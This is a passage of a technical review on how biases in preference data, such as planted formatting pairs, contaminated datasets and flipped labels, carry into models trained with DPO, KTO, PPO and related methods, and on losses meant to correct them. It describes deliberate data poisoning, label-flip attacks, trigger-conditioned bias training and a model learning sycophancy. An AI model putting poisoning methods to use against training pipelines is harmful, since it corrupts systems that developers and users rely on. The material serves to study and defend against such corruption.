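SFT uses only the chosen responses, so a model that fits them well will show a feature about as often as they do. DPO depends on the contrast between chosen and rejected responses. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, show that the policy that minimises the DPO loss is

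$$\pi_{\mathrm{DPO}}(y \mid x) \propto \left(\frac{\pi_w(y \mid x)}{\pi_l(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta} \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

where $\pi_w$ and $\pi_l$ are the distributions of chosen and rejected responses, drawn independently of each other. If a feature is also unrelated to everything else in a response, DPO shifts its log-odds by the difference between its log-odds in the chosen and rejected responses, divided by $\beta$. The table shows the results for $\beta = 0.1$ and a reference policy that uses the feature half the time.

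| Chosen responses with the feature | Rejected responses with the feature | Rate after SFT | Rate after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 70% | 70% | 50% |
| 52% | 48% | 52% | 83% |
| 60% | 40% | 60% | 99.97% |

A model can therefore learn a habit from SFT that it would not learn from DPO, and DPO can turn a slight imbalance in the pairs into near-certain behavior. These effects describe training carried to its end point, but real DPO runs usually stop well before then.

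### Three methods on nine contaminated datasets

Shuieh and colleagues compared SFT, DPO and KTO. They trained Llama models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters on nine datasets with the markers and narrowed ranges described earlier, at 10% or 90% contamination, which produced 162 trained models. The tasks were grade-school maths problems, questions about a passage, and writing under constraints such as a word limit. The test problems were always more varied than the training data. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over the three model sizes, at 10% and then at 90% contamination.

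| Task and contamination | SFT | DPO | KTO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths: keyword | 55.1 → 56.7 | 77.5 → 78.1 | 80.2 → 80.7 |
| Maths: answers from 1 to 5 | 53.8 → 64.3 | 78.7 → 77.9 | 80.0 → 75.1 |
| Passage: keyword | 46.6 → 46.9 | 30.5 → 30.7 | 31.1 → 30.6 |
| Passage: date | 39.9 → 42.3 | 31.1 → 30.2 | 30.4 → 31.7 |
| Passage: answer never near the start | 43.9 → 32.0 | 30.5 → 30.1 | 30.2 → 29.0 |
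| Passage: "no answer" | 46.5 → 10.8 | 30.9 → 28.4 | 30.7 → 20.0 |
| Writing: three-word vocabulary | 38.5 → 32.9 | 40.1 → 37.1 | 38.4 → 39.9 |
| Writing: word limit and special ending | 0 → 0 | 3.9 → 4.2 | 0.1 → 0.2 |
| Writing: banned word and special ending | 0 → 0 | 11.9 → 13.3 | 0.2 → 0.6 |

On maths, DPO and KTO beat SFT by 11 to 26 points. On questions about a passage, SFT did better in every setting except one, where 90% of the data had "no answer" as the chosen response. In that setting, SFT's accuracy fell from 46.5% to 10.8%, as expected of a method that copies its targets. Two of the writing tasks were so hard that most scores were close to zero, so they could not have shown much of a decline.

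More contamination often did no harm. Of the 27 averages, 13 rose, 12 fell and 2 stayed at zero. DPO looks especially stable, with no average changing by more than 3 points, but this may be because it changed the models very little. Shuieh and colleagues ran SFT for three passes over the data, and DPO for one pass at about a seventh of SFT's learning rate, with 512 examples in each update. The maths problems come from GSM8K, a public dataset with about 7,500 training problems, so with one pair per problem, DPO would have made only about 15 updates. The results include no scores for the models before training, so we can't tell whether DPO was robust to the contamination or the models barely learned from any of the data.

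Accuracy also doesn't measure whether a model learned the bias. A model can use the word "number" in every solution and still get the sums right. Shuieh and colleagues do not report how often the models used the planted keywords, so their results show only whether the contamination made the models' answers less accurate.

### How much one run per setting can show

Each of the 162 models comes from a single training run. Li (2026) repeated runs with different random seeds in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, which gives some idea of how much the scores might change by chance. On GSM8K, the standard deviation between runs of a 1.5-billion-parameter model was about 0.6 points for SFT and DPO and 1.8 for KTO. For DPO on a 3-billion-parameter model it was 2.0, but that comes from only two runs.

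Suppose every run in the table has a standard deviation of 2 points. Each average covers three models, so chance alone would move the difference between two averages by up to about 3.2 points 95% of the time. Only 6 of the 27 changes are larger than that:

- SFT fell on "no answer" (by 35.7 points), on late answers (11.9) and on the three-word vocabulary (5.6), but rose by 10.5 on maths problems with small answers.
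- KTO fell on "no answer" (by 10.7) and on maths problems with small answers (4.9).

None of the six involves a keyword or a date. This kind of noise is also too small to explain the large gaps between methods, but the different training settings may explain part of them. Li used other models and clean data, so 3.2 points is only a rough threshold.

KTO's fall on "no answer" came mostly from the 8-billion-parameter model, which dropped from 29.7% to 6.9%. The smaller model fell only to 21.9% and the larger one to 31.2%. This result needs caution because there is no obvious reason for the middle size to do worst. A few repeat runs would show whether it was chance.

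Repeating a training run with different seeds helps only if the seeds change the training. Li found a bug in the training code that had made runs with different seeds identical, which could easily be mistaken for evidence that a method is stable. After fixing it, Li still found that the ranking of methods depended on model size. SFT beat DPO and KTO at 1.5 billion parameters but lost to both at 7 billion. None of the 19 DPO variants that Li tested was significantly more accurate than ordinary DPO, and one, SimPO, was 11.5 points worse. These tests had no planted bias, so they don't show whether the variants differ in how much bias they learn.

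### A few hundred pairs can bias a reward model

In experiments first posted in 2024, Zhang and colleagues directly measured how much a reward model learns format biases from its training pairs. They started with 71,600 UltraFeedback pairs from which they had removed every example with bold text or lists. They then added pairs in which the chosen response used bold text or a list and the rejected response was the same text without that formatting, and trained an 8-billion-parameter reward model on the mixture. The table shows how often the model preferred the formatted version in 200 test pairs per format.

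| Planted pairs | Approximate number | Preferred bold text | Preferred lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 100 | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 250 | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 500 | 88.0% | 77.5% |
| 1.40% | 1,000 | not tested | 79.5% |

A reward model trained on both biases at once, with 0.70% bold pairs and 1.40% list pairs, preferred bold text 83% of the time and lists 80%.

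Only 0.14% of the pairs are discordant, meaning that just one response has a list, but the response with the list wins every one of them, so its log-odds of winning are infinite. If Zhang and colleagues had left in thousands of ordinary discordant pairs with fair labels, the same 100 planted pairs would probably have had much less effect.

These percentages are skews, so they don't show the size of the reward model's bonus for a format. They are also uncertain by about 6 or 7 points either way, so the difference between 57.5% and 61.0% for bold text could easily be chance. The jump from 51.0% to 71.5% for lists is far too large to be chance. In *PoisonBench*, Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2025) found that the effect of deliberately corrupted preference data grows roughly with the logarithm of its share of the dataset.

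### Offline and online training

A biased reward model matters when a policy learns from it. In offline training, the policy learns from a fixed set of responses collected beforehand. In online training, the policy keeps generating new responses and learns from the scores the reward model gives them.

Zhang and colleagues tried offline and iterative DPO with the reward model that had learned to favour bold text and lists. They started from a model that seldom used bold text. Offline DPO used pairs built from all 60,000 prompts at once. Iterative DPO split the same prompts into three rounds and sampled new responses from the updated model in each. They also trained a model with PPO.

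| Model | Outputs with bold text | Outputs with lists | AlpacaEval 2 win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.4% | 27.0% | 10.2% |
| Offline DPO | 4.2% | 44.8% | 21.4% |
| Iterative DPO | 26.9% | 55.6% | 33.1% |
| PPO | 22.7% | 46.9% | 28.8% |

The two online methods, PPO and iterative DPO, both used bold text at least five times as often as offline DPO. Only iterative DPO used lists clearly more often than offline DPO, since the 2-point difference between PPO and offline DPO could be due to chance. After its first round of 20,000 prompts, the iterative model was already about as biased as the offline model was after 60,000. More prompts had added little to the offline model's bias, but the iterative model kept getting more biased because it trained on new samples from a changing policy.

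A fixed set of responses limits what DPO can reward. If the starting model uses bold text in 1 answer out of 270, few pairs contain any. Once the first round of training has made bold text more common, many more pairs in the next round differ in it, and the reward model can favour it again.

Besides sampling, the methods differed in how strongly they penalized drift from the starting model, which may explain part of the extra bias. Zhang and colleagues replaced the reference policy after each round of iterative DPO, so the penalty applied only to drift within a round, not to the total distance from the starting model. Three rounds could in principle shift the log-odds three times as far as one. PPO's penalty was also much weaker, with an initial KL coefficient of 0.01, against 0.1 for DPO.

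It's also unclear how much of the bold text came from the planted pairs. Zhang and colleagues list another team's iterative DPO model, trained from the same starting point with a reward model that had no planted bias, and it used bold text in 41.5% of its answers, more than any other model in the table. When they ran offline DPO on a different model using the reward model trained without the planted pairs, bold text and lists still became more common. Running iterative DPO with that reward model would be the right control.

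The rising win rates on AlpacaEval 2 may not mean the answers improved, because the judge is GPT-4, and in Zhang and colleagues' tests GPT-4 Turbo favoured the bold version of otherwise identical responses 89.5% of the time. On GSM8K, iterative DPO raised accuracy from 76.9% to 80.5%, while PPO lowered it to 73.6%.

Best-of-N sampling usually picks up less of a bias because it can only choose among responses the model already writes. *Alignment Tampering* (Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee, 2026) compared it with PPO and DPO on a model whose better answers tended to contain an irrelevant keyword. The preference labels were based only on quality. PPO and DPO both raised the share of answers with the keyword from 19% to 100%, while choosing the best of 16 samples raised it from 20% to 60%. If each sample had a 20% chance of containing the keyword, even a reward model that always chose an answer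 with the keyword when one was available would reach only 97%.

Four other reward models slightly penalized the keyword, but best-of-N selection with them also made it more common. Answers containing the keyword tended to be better, so selecting for quality also selected for the keyword. A reward model can therefore pass every counterfactual test and still make a feature more common, if that feature is correlated with quality in the policy's outputs.

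### Deleting pairs and splitting the reward

Zhang and colleagues also tried to remove a reward model's natural preference for bold text and lists. Deleting every pair in which either response had one of these formats removed the preference, but it also removed 57% of the training data.

Their alternative was a reward model with two outputs, or heads. One head, $r_Q$, scores quality, and the other, $r_F$, scores format. Their sum has to explain the labels in the usual way, and an extra loss separates them:

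$$\lambda\big(|\mathrm{corr}(r_Q, n)| - \mathrm{corr}(r_F, n)\big)$$

Here $n$ counts the bold words or list items in a response, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The loss pushes the quality head towards no correlation with the format and the format head towards a strong one. After training, developers keep only the quality head. (The published text names the format head at this point, which must be a slip.)

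Bold text is so rare that many training batches contain none, which makes the correlation unreliable. Grouping the pairs that contain bold text, and skipping the penalty for batches without it, solved most of this problem. With $\lambda = 0.1$, accuracy on ordinary chat was 98.0% with grouping and 84.2% without it.

The table compares the two approaches, with $\lambda = 0.2$ for the two-head model. The last four columns give accuracy on RewardBench, a public set of preference pairs for testing reward models, after Zhang and colleagues removed pairs whose responses differ in these formats.

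| Reward model | Prefers bold | Prefers lists | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 89.0% | 92.5% | 98.3% | 71.4% | 83.1% | 85.1% |
| Pairs deleted | 49.0% | 52.5% | 92.2% | 64.4% | 75.5% | 81.4% |
| Two heads | 50.5% | 53.0% | 97.2% | 72.8% | 82.9% | 89.7% |

Deleting pairs lowered accuracy by 4 to 8 points in every category, while the two-head model lost almost no accuracy. Zhang and colleagues attribute the drop to the smaller dataset. That is likely, but they could have tested it by deleting a random 57% of the pairs. They didn't train a policy with the corrected reward model, so we don't know whether the bias would stay low under PPO or iterative DPO.

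### When the chosen response carries the bias

If DPO learned mainly from the chosen response, dataset builders could worry less about what the rejected one contains. Pan and colleagues tested whether this holds for response quality. They scored several responses to each prompt with another reward model, then built datasets that varied the chosen response's score separately from the gap between the chosen and rejected scores. They report length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2, averaged over three runs.

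Pan and colleagues conclude that the quality of the chosen response matters most. When they held the quality gap between chosen and rejected responses near 3.5, better chosen responses raised the win rate from 24.3% to 33.0%. When they kept the same chosen responses and widened the gap from 1.9 to 3.5, the win rate rose only from 31.6% to 33.0%. In a second comparison of this kind, more than tripling the gap added only 0.8 points. However, they measured quality by a reward model's score, so some of the "better" responses may only have had a style that the reward model scored highly.

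This result does not apply to spurious features. Pan and colleagues argue that changing the rejected responses makes little difference if it affects only kinds of response that are rare among the chosen ones, because the ratio $\pi_w/\pi_l$ is already small there. But a planted feature is common among the chosen responses. If 70% of them have a list, raising the share of lists among the rejected responses from 30% to 70% removes the difference that would lead DPO to favour lists, even if the quality of the rejected responses stays the same.

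The rejected responses can also come from the model as it trains, while the chosen ones stay fixed. Pan and colleagues proved that, for small $\beta$, DPO then behaves almost like SFT on the chosen responses, with a penalty for drifting. Win rates on UltraFeedback prompts were also similar, at 37.6% for this version of DPO and 35.8% for SFT. A model trained this way should therefore move towards the habits of whoever wrote the chosen responses. Balancing a feature across the original pairs would not prevent this, because training no longer uses their rejected responses.

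Some datasets contain such a bias by construction. A cheap way to make pairs is to take every chosen response from a large model and every rejected one from a smaller model in the same family. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, point out that any habit that differs between the two models then predicts the label. If the large model uses a feature at rate $p_c$ and the small one at rate $p_r$, someone who saw only that feature could guess the label with accuracy

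$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\,|p_c - p_r|$$

The difference $p_c - p_r$ is the mean feature difference from earlier, so it is another way to express the dose. The overall difference may be zero even when the data is biased. For example, if the large model uses more headings in maths and fewer in coding, the differences can cancel out while the feature still predicts the label within each subject. A builder should therefore check the difference for each type of prompt.

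Curci and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter model separately on datasets that each used responses from a single pair of models, and on a mixed dataset with the same prompts, responses from many models and labels from an AI judge. The mixed dataset raised the model's average benchmark score by 4.8 points. The single-pair datasets lowered it by 0.1 on average, although DPO ranked their training pairs much more accurately. In the data from one pair of Qwen models, the chosen response was longer 82% of the time, against 55% in the mixed data. Drawing responses from nine models without a judge helped three of the four models they tested, but less than the judged data did. They did not remove the stylistic differences and retrain, so the evidence that style caused the poor results is indirect.

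DPO can improve a model even when the chosen responses are wrong. In *Decomposing the Delta* (2026), it raised a model's accuracy on maths from 71.1% to between 71.9% and 73.0% with every combination of correct and incorrect responses, including pairs in which both were wrong. In those pairs, something other than a correct final answer must have separated the chosen responses from the rejected ones. It may have been better reasoning, but these scores alone can't rule out style.

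### Why the results differ

Reward models, DPO and PPO can all learn a feature that reliably accompanies the preferred response. Shuieh and colleagues' stable scores are consistent with this, because a keyword can spread through a model's answers without making them wrong. Accuracy fell most when the bias replaced the answer itself, as "no answer" did. The task therefore affects how visible a bias is, as well as how much of it a model learns.

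The studies differ widely in how many pairs it took to produce a bias. About 100 pairs were enough to make Zhang and colleagues' reward model favour lists, but in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026), a model needed at least 75,000 pairs to become as sycophantic as one trained on the full dataset. Zhang and colleagues planted pairs that each isolated one format. The sycophancy came from ordinary pairs, and the signal was spread so thinly across them that removing over 70% of the data left the behaviour unchanged. The number of planted pairs needed to produce a bias is therefore a poor guide to how much natural data it would take.

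The effect of a biased feature also depends on how often the rest of the data contradicts it. *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) describes agents that learned, through reinforcement learning, to choose a tool from a superficial cue in the prompt. The habit grew with the correlation between cue and task and largely disappeared below about 80%. In the simple theory, DPO has no such threshold, and labels that favour a feature 60% of the time still give it weight. But the agents could also work out from the task which tool they needed, so following a cue that was often wrong reduced their reward. A DPO dataset penalises a list only if some of its labels do.

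The effect also depends on the model that supplies the responses. Hahm and colleagues used their biased preference data to train new reward models for two ordinary models that had no link between the keyword and quality. PPO then raised the keyword's rate only from 10% to 21% in one and from 11% to 15% in the other. Online training amplifies a bias most when the policy already produces the feature alongside good answers, because each new batch of samples then contains more such answers for the reward model to score highly.

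## Losses that correct for random label errors

DPO treats every label as correct. Several variants allow for wrong labels by changing the loss instead of the data. Older variants assume that every label has the same chance of being wrong, which suits random noise but not a planted bias. Newer variants let that chance depend on the response pair.

### Soft labels

Let $m$ be a pair's margin, the implicit reward of the recorded winner minus that of the loser, and let $\ell(m) = -\log\sigma(m)$ be the ordinary DPO loss. Conservative DPO (cDPO), which Eric Mitchell proposed in 2023, mixes in the loss for the opposite label:

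$$(1-\epsilon)\,\ell(m) + \epsilon\,\ell(-m)$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the developer's estimate of the flip rate. Because $\ell(-m) = \ell(m) + m$, the loss equals $\ell(m) + \epsilon m$, so cDPO is DPO plus a penalty on the margin. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, a pair's cDPO loss is lowest at a margin of 1.39, where the model gives the recorded label a probability of 80%, while its DPO loss keeps falling as the margin grows.

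The penalty guards against overconfidence but does not correct for the noise. In the earlier example, randomly flipping 20% of the labels weakened a preference from 1.0 to 0.57 in log-odds. cDPO then mixes in another 20% of opposite labels, so the model learns a preference of only 0.34. It still ranks the two responses correctly, but with even less confidence than the noisy labels justify.

### Deriving the rDPO loss

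Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, looked for a corrected loss $\hat\ell$ whose average over random flips equals the clean loss. A flip swaps the winner and the loser, which reverses the sign of the margin. Applying the requirement to both possible clean labels gives two equations:

$$(1-\epsilon)\,\hat\ell(m) + \epsilon\,\hat\ell(-m) = \ell(m)$$
$$(1-\epsilon)\,\hat\ell(-m) + \epsilon\,\hat\ell(m) = \ell(-m)$$

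Multiply the first by $1-\epsilon$ and the second by $\epsilon$, then subtract. The terms in $\hat\ell(-m)$ cancel, and $(1-\epsilon)^2 - \epsilon^2 = 1-2\epsilon$, so

$$\hat\ell(m) = \frac{(1-\epsilon)\,\ell(m) - \epsilon\,\ell(-m)}{1-2\epsilon}$$

This is the loss for robust DPO (rDPO). To check it, take a flip rate of 0.2 and a margin of 1. The clean loss is 0.313, and the loss for the opposite label is 1.313. The corrected losses are

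$$\hat\ell(1) = \frac{0.8 \times 0.313 - 0.2 \times 1.313}{0.6} = -0.020, \qquad \hat\ell(-1) = \frac{0.8 \times 1.313 - 0.2 \times 0.313}{0.6} = 1.647$$

and their weighted average, $0.8 \times (-0.020) + 0.2 \times 1.647$, is 0.313 again.

The rDPO loss also simplifies, to $\ell(m) - \frac{\epsilon}{1-2\epsilon}\,m$, so it rewards a larger margin where cDPO penalises it. The table shows how hard each loss pushes the model towards the recorded winner when the margin in favour of the better response is 1 and $\epsilon = 0.2$. The last column is the average push towards the better response.

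| Loss | Push if the label is right | Push if the label is flipped | Average towards the better response |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, clean labels | 0.27 | | 0.27 |
| DPO | 0.27 | 0.73 | 0.07 |
| cDPO | 0.07 | 0.53 | −0.05 |
| rDPO | 0.60 | 1.06 | 0.27 |

rDPO pushes harder on every label, including the wrong ones, and relies on the right ones outnumbering them. This makes training noisier. Chowdhury and colleagues estimate that rDPO needs about $1/(1-2\epsilon)^2$ times as many pairs as DPO with clean labels, which is 2.8 times as many at a flip rate of 20% and 25 times as many at 40%. At 50% the labels carry no information and the formula divides by zero. The developer also has to supply $\epsilon$, usually by trying several values on held-out data.

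The rDPO loss also poses a risk for large models, because the loss on a single pair falls without limit as the margin grows. A model that can memorise its training pairs can therefore keep lowering the loss by increasing their margins. The proofs avoid this problem by assuming bounded parameters.

In their first experiment, Chowdhury and colleagues trained GPT-2 Large to write positive continuations of film reviews. They used a sentiment classifier as the true reward and flipped 40% of the labels on 10,000 pairs. After 1,000 steps, the average reward was 0.99 for rDPO, 0.88 for DPO and 0.83 for cDPO. DPO with clean labels also scored 0.99. But the task was easy, and the 10,000 noisy pairs, equivalent to about 400 clean ones by the formula above, may have been enough to learn it. On Anthropic's dialogue data, with $\epsilon$ set to 0.1, rDPO improved the win rate of a 7-billion-parameter Llama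 model by 51%, DPO by 46% and cDPO by 39%.

### Down-weighting labels that the model finds unlikely

Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models*, proposed a loss that needs no flip rate. Dr. DPO, short for Distributionally Robustifying DPO, replaces the average of the losses with

$$-\beta' \log \mathbb{E}\big[\exp(-\ell(m)/\beta')\big]$$

In the gradient, each pair then gets an extra weight proportional to $\sigma(m)^{1/\beta'}$. At the default $\beta' = 1$, this factor is the model's probability for the recorded label. A smaller $\beta'$ shifts more weight to pairs with lower loss. For two pairs with losses of 0.1 and 1.0, the weights are 1.42 and 0.58 at $\beta' = 1$, but about 2 and 0 at $\beta' = 0.1$.

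At $\beta' = 1$, a pair's influence is therefore proportional to $\sigma(m)\,\sigma(-m)$ instead of DPO's $\sigma(-m)$. This influence peaks at a margin of 0 and is equally low at −3 and +3. Dr. DPO learns mostly from pairs with margins near 0, and largely ignores pairs whose labels strongly contradict the model's ranking. Wu and colleagues describe this as optimising for the worst case, but *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) points out that a true worst-case loss would give more weight to high-loss pairs.

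In 2024, Wu and colleagues tested Dr. DPO by randomly flipping labels in Anthropic's dialogue data and training a 2.8-billion-parameter model on it. The table gives the percentage of test pairs in which the model ranked the chosen response higher.

| Method | 0% flipped | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 63.6 | 62.3 | 61.3 | 58.5 | 55.2 |
| rDPO | 64.4 | 62.7 | 62.5 | 60.6 | 57.1 |
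| Dr. DPO | 66.2 | 65.4 | 64.2 | 62.7 | 58.8 |

cDPO scored about the same as DPO. Dr. DPO was ahead even without added flips, which Wu and colleagues attribute to errors already in the data. Its accuracy still fell by 7 points as the flip rate rose to 40%, almost as much as DPO's. Yet its win rate, with GPT-4 comparing its answers to the dataset's chosen responses, rose from 57% to 62%. It is hard to see why flipping 40% of the labels would improve a model's answers, so the win rates may be unreliable.

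### Judging each label separately

By late 2026, the best results on random flips came from methods that estimate the reliability of each label separately. RW-DPO, which Luo and colleagues published in October 2026, gives every pair a reliability $w$ between 0 and 1. If the model's probability for the recorded label is $p$, the loss replaces $p$ with $wp + (1-w)(1-p)$. At $w = 1$ this is ordinary DPO, at $w = 0.5$ the pair has no effect, and at $w = 0$ the label counts as reversed. A penalty keeps $w$ at exactly 1 unless the model's prediction clearly contradicts the label. PLC-DPO, also from 2026, uses the margin to estimate whether a pair is clean, flipped or tied, and blends the losses for these cases.

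Luo and colleagues compared the methods on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, giving cDPO and rDPO the true flip rate. The table shows how often a reward model scored each method's answers higher than those of a DPO model trained without added flips, averaged over three seeds.

| Method | 0% flipped | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 50.0 | 45.9 | 41.7 | 34.5 |
| cDPO | | 43.9 | 36.6 | 29.9 |
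| rDPO | | 49.4 | 46.6 | 40.0 |
| PLC-DPO | 53.8 | 53.7 | 54.2 | 54.0 |
| RW-DPO | 52.8 | 53.4 | 53.7 | 55.1 |

rDPO made up most of the loss at 10% flips but only about a third of it at 30%. The extra noise in its training may be the reason, since at that flip rate the roughly 20,000 pairs are worth about 3,200 clean ones.

The two newer methods, PLC-DPO and RW-DPO, performed steadily as labels were flipped, but this may not be because they found the wrong labels. PLC-DPO's corrections fell on flipped pairs no more often than random corrections would have, yet it did as well as RW-DPO. RW-DPO was more selective, but it flagged only about 30% of the flipped labels, along with 11 to 13% of the clean ones. Both methods also beat DPO when no flips were added, so part of their advantage comes from something other than handling those flips, perhaps from handling errors already in UltraFeedback.

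A single vote is also weak evidence of whether its label is wrong. Luo and colleagues proved that if correct and flipped labels are equally common, even someone who knew the true margin would misjudge whether a label was flipped 27% of the time at a margin of 1 and 5% of the time at a margin of 3.

### Why one flip rate cannot remove a shared bias

Suppose lists win 73% of the discordant pairs of equal quality, a bias of 1.0 in log-odds. With a flip rate of 0.2, rDPO assumes that random flips have pulled this share towards 50%, and fits the share that clean labels would have had:

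$$\frac{p-\epsilon}{1-2\epsilon} = \frac{0.731-0.2}{0.6} = 0.885$$

In log-odds this is 2.04, so the correction has doubled the bias. At a flip rate of 0.3, the formula gives 1.08, which is too high to be a probability, and rDPO would raise the margin without limit.

cDPO fits a share of 64%, or 0.57 in log-odds. That looks like a partial cure, but a difference in quality that wins 73% of votes shrinks to 0.57 as well. In both losses, the flip rate only stretches or shrinks the distance between a vote share and 50%. No rate below 50% can make a winning feature neutral.

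The same is true when quality and the feature vary together. In the earlier two-feature example, DPO gave quality a weight of 1.67 and the spurious feature 1.10. Adding the margin terms to the small-margin equation, with $\epsilon = 0.2$, changes these weights to 2.78 and 1.83 under rDPO, and to 1.00 and 0.66 under cDPO. The spurious feature has about two-thirds the weight of quality in all three cases.

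In simulations by Luo and colleagues, rDPO did no better than DPO when label flips depended on an irrelevant, skewed feature. The angle between the learned preference and the true one was 0.591 for DPO and 0.592 for rDPO, against 0.153 for a model trained on the correct labels. RW-DPO reduced the angle only to 0.566.

Dr. DPO can do worse than DPO when label errors are not random. *Learning Where It Matters* (2026) repeated its test with flips that depended on response length. Dr. DPO's accuracy fell from 66.2% without flips to 49.2% at a flip rate of 20% and 44.9% at 40%, both worse than guessing, while DPO scored 54.3% and 52.0%. With random flips at 40%, Dr. DPO was slightly better than DPO, at 58.8% against 57.0%. The likely reason is that once a model has learned a pattern from the wrong labels, correct labels that contradict it look like errors, and Dr. DPO gives them less weight. *Robust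 Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* raises the same concern about deliberate tampering. In the length test, DPO did worse at 10% than at 20%, so small differences between these scores may be due to chance.

### Letting the flip rate depend on the pair

*When Human Preferences Flip*, from December 2025, replaces the single flip rate with one for each pair, $\epsilon_x$. Its method, Flipping-Aware DPO (FA-DPO), minimises

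$$-\log\big((1-\epsilon_x)\,p + \epsilon_x(1-p)\big)$$

where $p$ is again the model's probability for the recorded label. A pair with a flip rate of 0.5 has no effect, and above 0.5 the push reverses. A logistic regression estimates $\epsilon_x$ from the lengths of the two responses, how probable the model finds them, and their implicit rewards. Training alternates between this regression and the language model.

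To test FA-DPO, the researchers added label errors with another logistic model, flipping a label whenever its output exceeded 0.8. They gave FA-DPO only the length features in these runs. The table shows the accuracy of a 1-billion-parameter model on clean UltraFeedback test pairs.

| Method | 10% flipped | 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 61.8 | 58.6 | 55.4 | 51.9 |
| cDPO | 62.6 | 59.0 | 56.7 | 53.9 |
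| rDPO | 65.9 | 61.7 | 56.9 | 47.7 |
| FA-DPO | 67.2 | 69.8 | 71.0 | 70.8 |

The flips barely affected FA-DPO. Results were similar for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, which reached 79% accuracy with FA-DPO and 65% with DPO at a flip rate of 40%. But the test suited FA-DPO well, because the planted errors followed a fixed rule of the type it is designed to detect, whereas real annotators err less predictably. FA-DPO also improved the models' answers by less than it improved accuracy. At a flip rate of 40%, the 1-billion-parameter model beat its starting point in 70% of comparisons after FA-DPO and in 64% after DPO.

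FA-DPO as published could not remove a preference for longer answers. Its flip-rate regression uses the average length of the two responses and the absolute difference between them, and neither changes if the responses swap places. The regression can learn that annotators make more mistakes when lengths differ a lot, but not that they favour the longer response. Among pairs with the same lengths, the correction assumes a constant flip rate. If the longer response wins 73% of equal-quality pairs and the regression estimates a flip rate of 10%, the correction raises that share to 79%. The preference disappears only at a flip rate of exactly 50%, where the model learns nothing from those pairs.

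Adding an input for which response is longer would let the regression represent the bias, but showing that the preference for length is undeserved would still require evidence beyond the votes. The proof that FA-DPO recovers the clean preferences assumes correct flip rates, and the proof that it finds those rates assumes that the model already matches the clean preferences.

### Learning the bias from examples

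Content-Aware Noise-Resilient Preference Optimization (CNRPO), which Afzali and colleagues proposed in March 2025, gets this evidence from an extra dataset for each bias. This dataset can be much smaller than the main one, but the bias has to be its only distortion. In the dataset for length bias, about half of the labels favoured a much longer response.

CNRPO first trains the model on this dataset with a trigger $t$, a special marker, added to every prompt. The model learns to show the bias when the trigger is present and to behave normally otherwise. Training on the main dataset then uses the loss

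$$-\log\sigma\big(\gamma\,h(x) - \beta\,h_{\text{ref}}(x) + \alpha\,h(x+t)\big)$$

where $h(x)$ is the log-probability of the winner minus that of the loser, $h_{\text{ref}}$ is the same quantity for the reference policy, and $h(x+t)$ is its value with the trigger. This step treats the last term as a fixed number. With several biases, each has its own trigger and its own $\alpha$.

The last term accounts for votes that the bias alone would explain. For a bias toward length, it might be +1 when the longer response won and −1 when the shorter one did. If the rest of the sum is 0, a win for the longer response pushes the model toward longer responses with a strength of 0.27, and a win for the shorter one pushes it toward shorter responses with a strength of 0.73. The two pushes cancel when the longer response wins 73% of equal-quality pairs. Unlike a flip rate, this correction depends on which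 response won, so it can remove the advantage of length while keeping the evidence about quality.

The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama model on UltraFeedback data in which 30% or 50% of the pairs favoured longer answers. They used GPT-4 to compare the model's answers with those of a fine-tuned baseline.

| Method | Tokens per answer (30% / 50% biased) | Win rate (30% / 50% biased) |
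|---|---|---|
| DPO | 407 / 418 | 36% / 35% |
| cDPO | 366 / 361 | 34% / 29% |
| rDPO | 450 / 472 | 57% / 58% |
| CNRPO | 363 / 352 | 49% / 46% |

rDPO's answers were longer than DPO's, as the calculation for a constant flip rate predicts. Its higher win rate may partly reflect a judge that likes long answers. The cDPO result is doubtful because the appendix prints its loss with the two weights swapped, which would train the model towards the rejected responses. That may be a misprint, but such a mistake in the code could also explain the low win rates. The evaluation used only 150 prompts, so each win rate is uncertain by about 8 points either way.

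CNRPO also helped against labels that favoured harmful answers. When such labels made up 5 to 15% of the data, a reward model gave CNRPO's answers harmfulness scores of 2.5 to 2.9, compared with 3.5 to 3.7 for DPO's. When the data contained both biases, CNRPO's answers were shorter and less harmful than those of the four other methods tested.

The developer must name each bias, supply examples of it and choose $\alpha$. Afzali and colleagues suggest starting with $\alpha$ at about a tenth of $\beta$ and raising it while watching both the bias and the overall quality. They used 0.45 for length and 0.1 for harmfulness. If $\alpha$ is too small, some of the bias remains, and if it is too large, the model learns to avoid the feature even where it helps. The developer can find the right value by raising $\alpha$ until the trained model gives about the same score to both versions in counterfactual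 pairs of equal quality.

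## Losses that correct for a named bias

CNRPO needs a set of examples for each bias. If a program can detect the biased feature, a developer can instead write the correction into the loss as a single number. Researchers first tried this with response length, which is easy to measure.

### A fixed penalty for each token

Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the goal that DPO solves and subtracted $\alpha|y|$ from the reward, where $|y|$ is the number of tokens in a response. The usual DPO algebra then gives the loss for length-regularised DPO (R-DPO):

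$$-\log\sigma\big(m + \alpha(|y_w| - |y_l|)\big)$$

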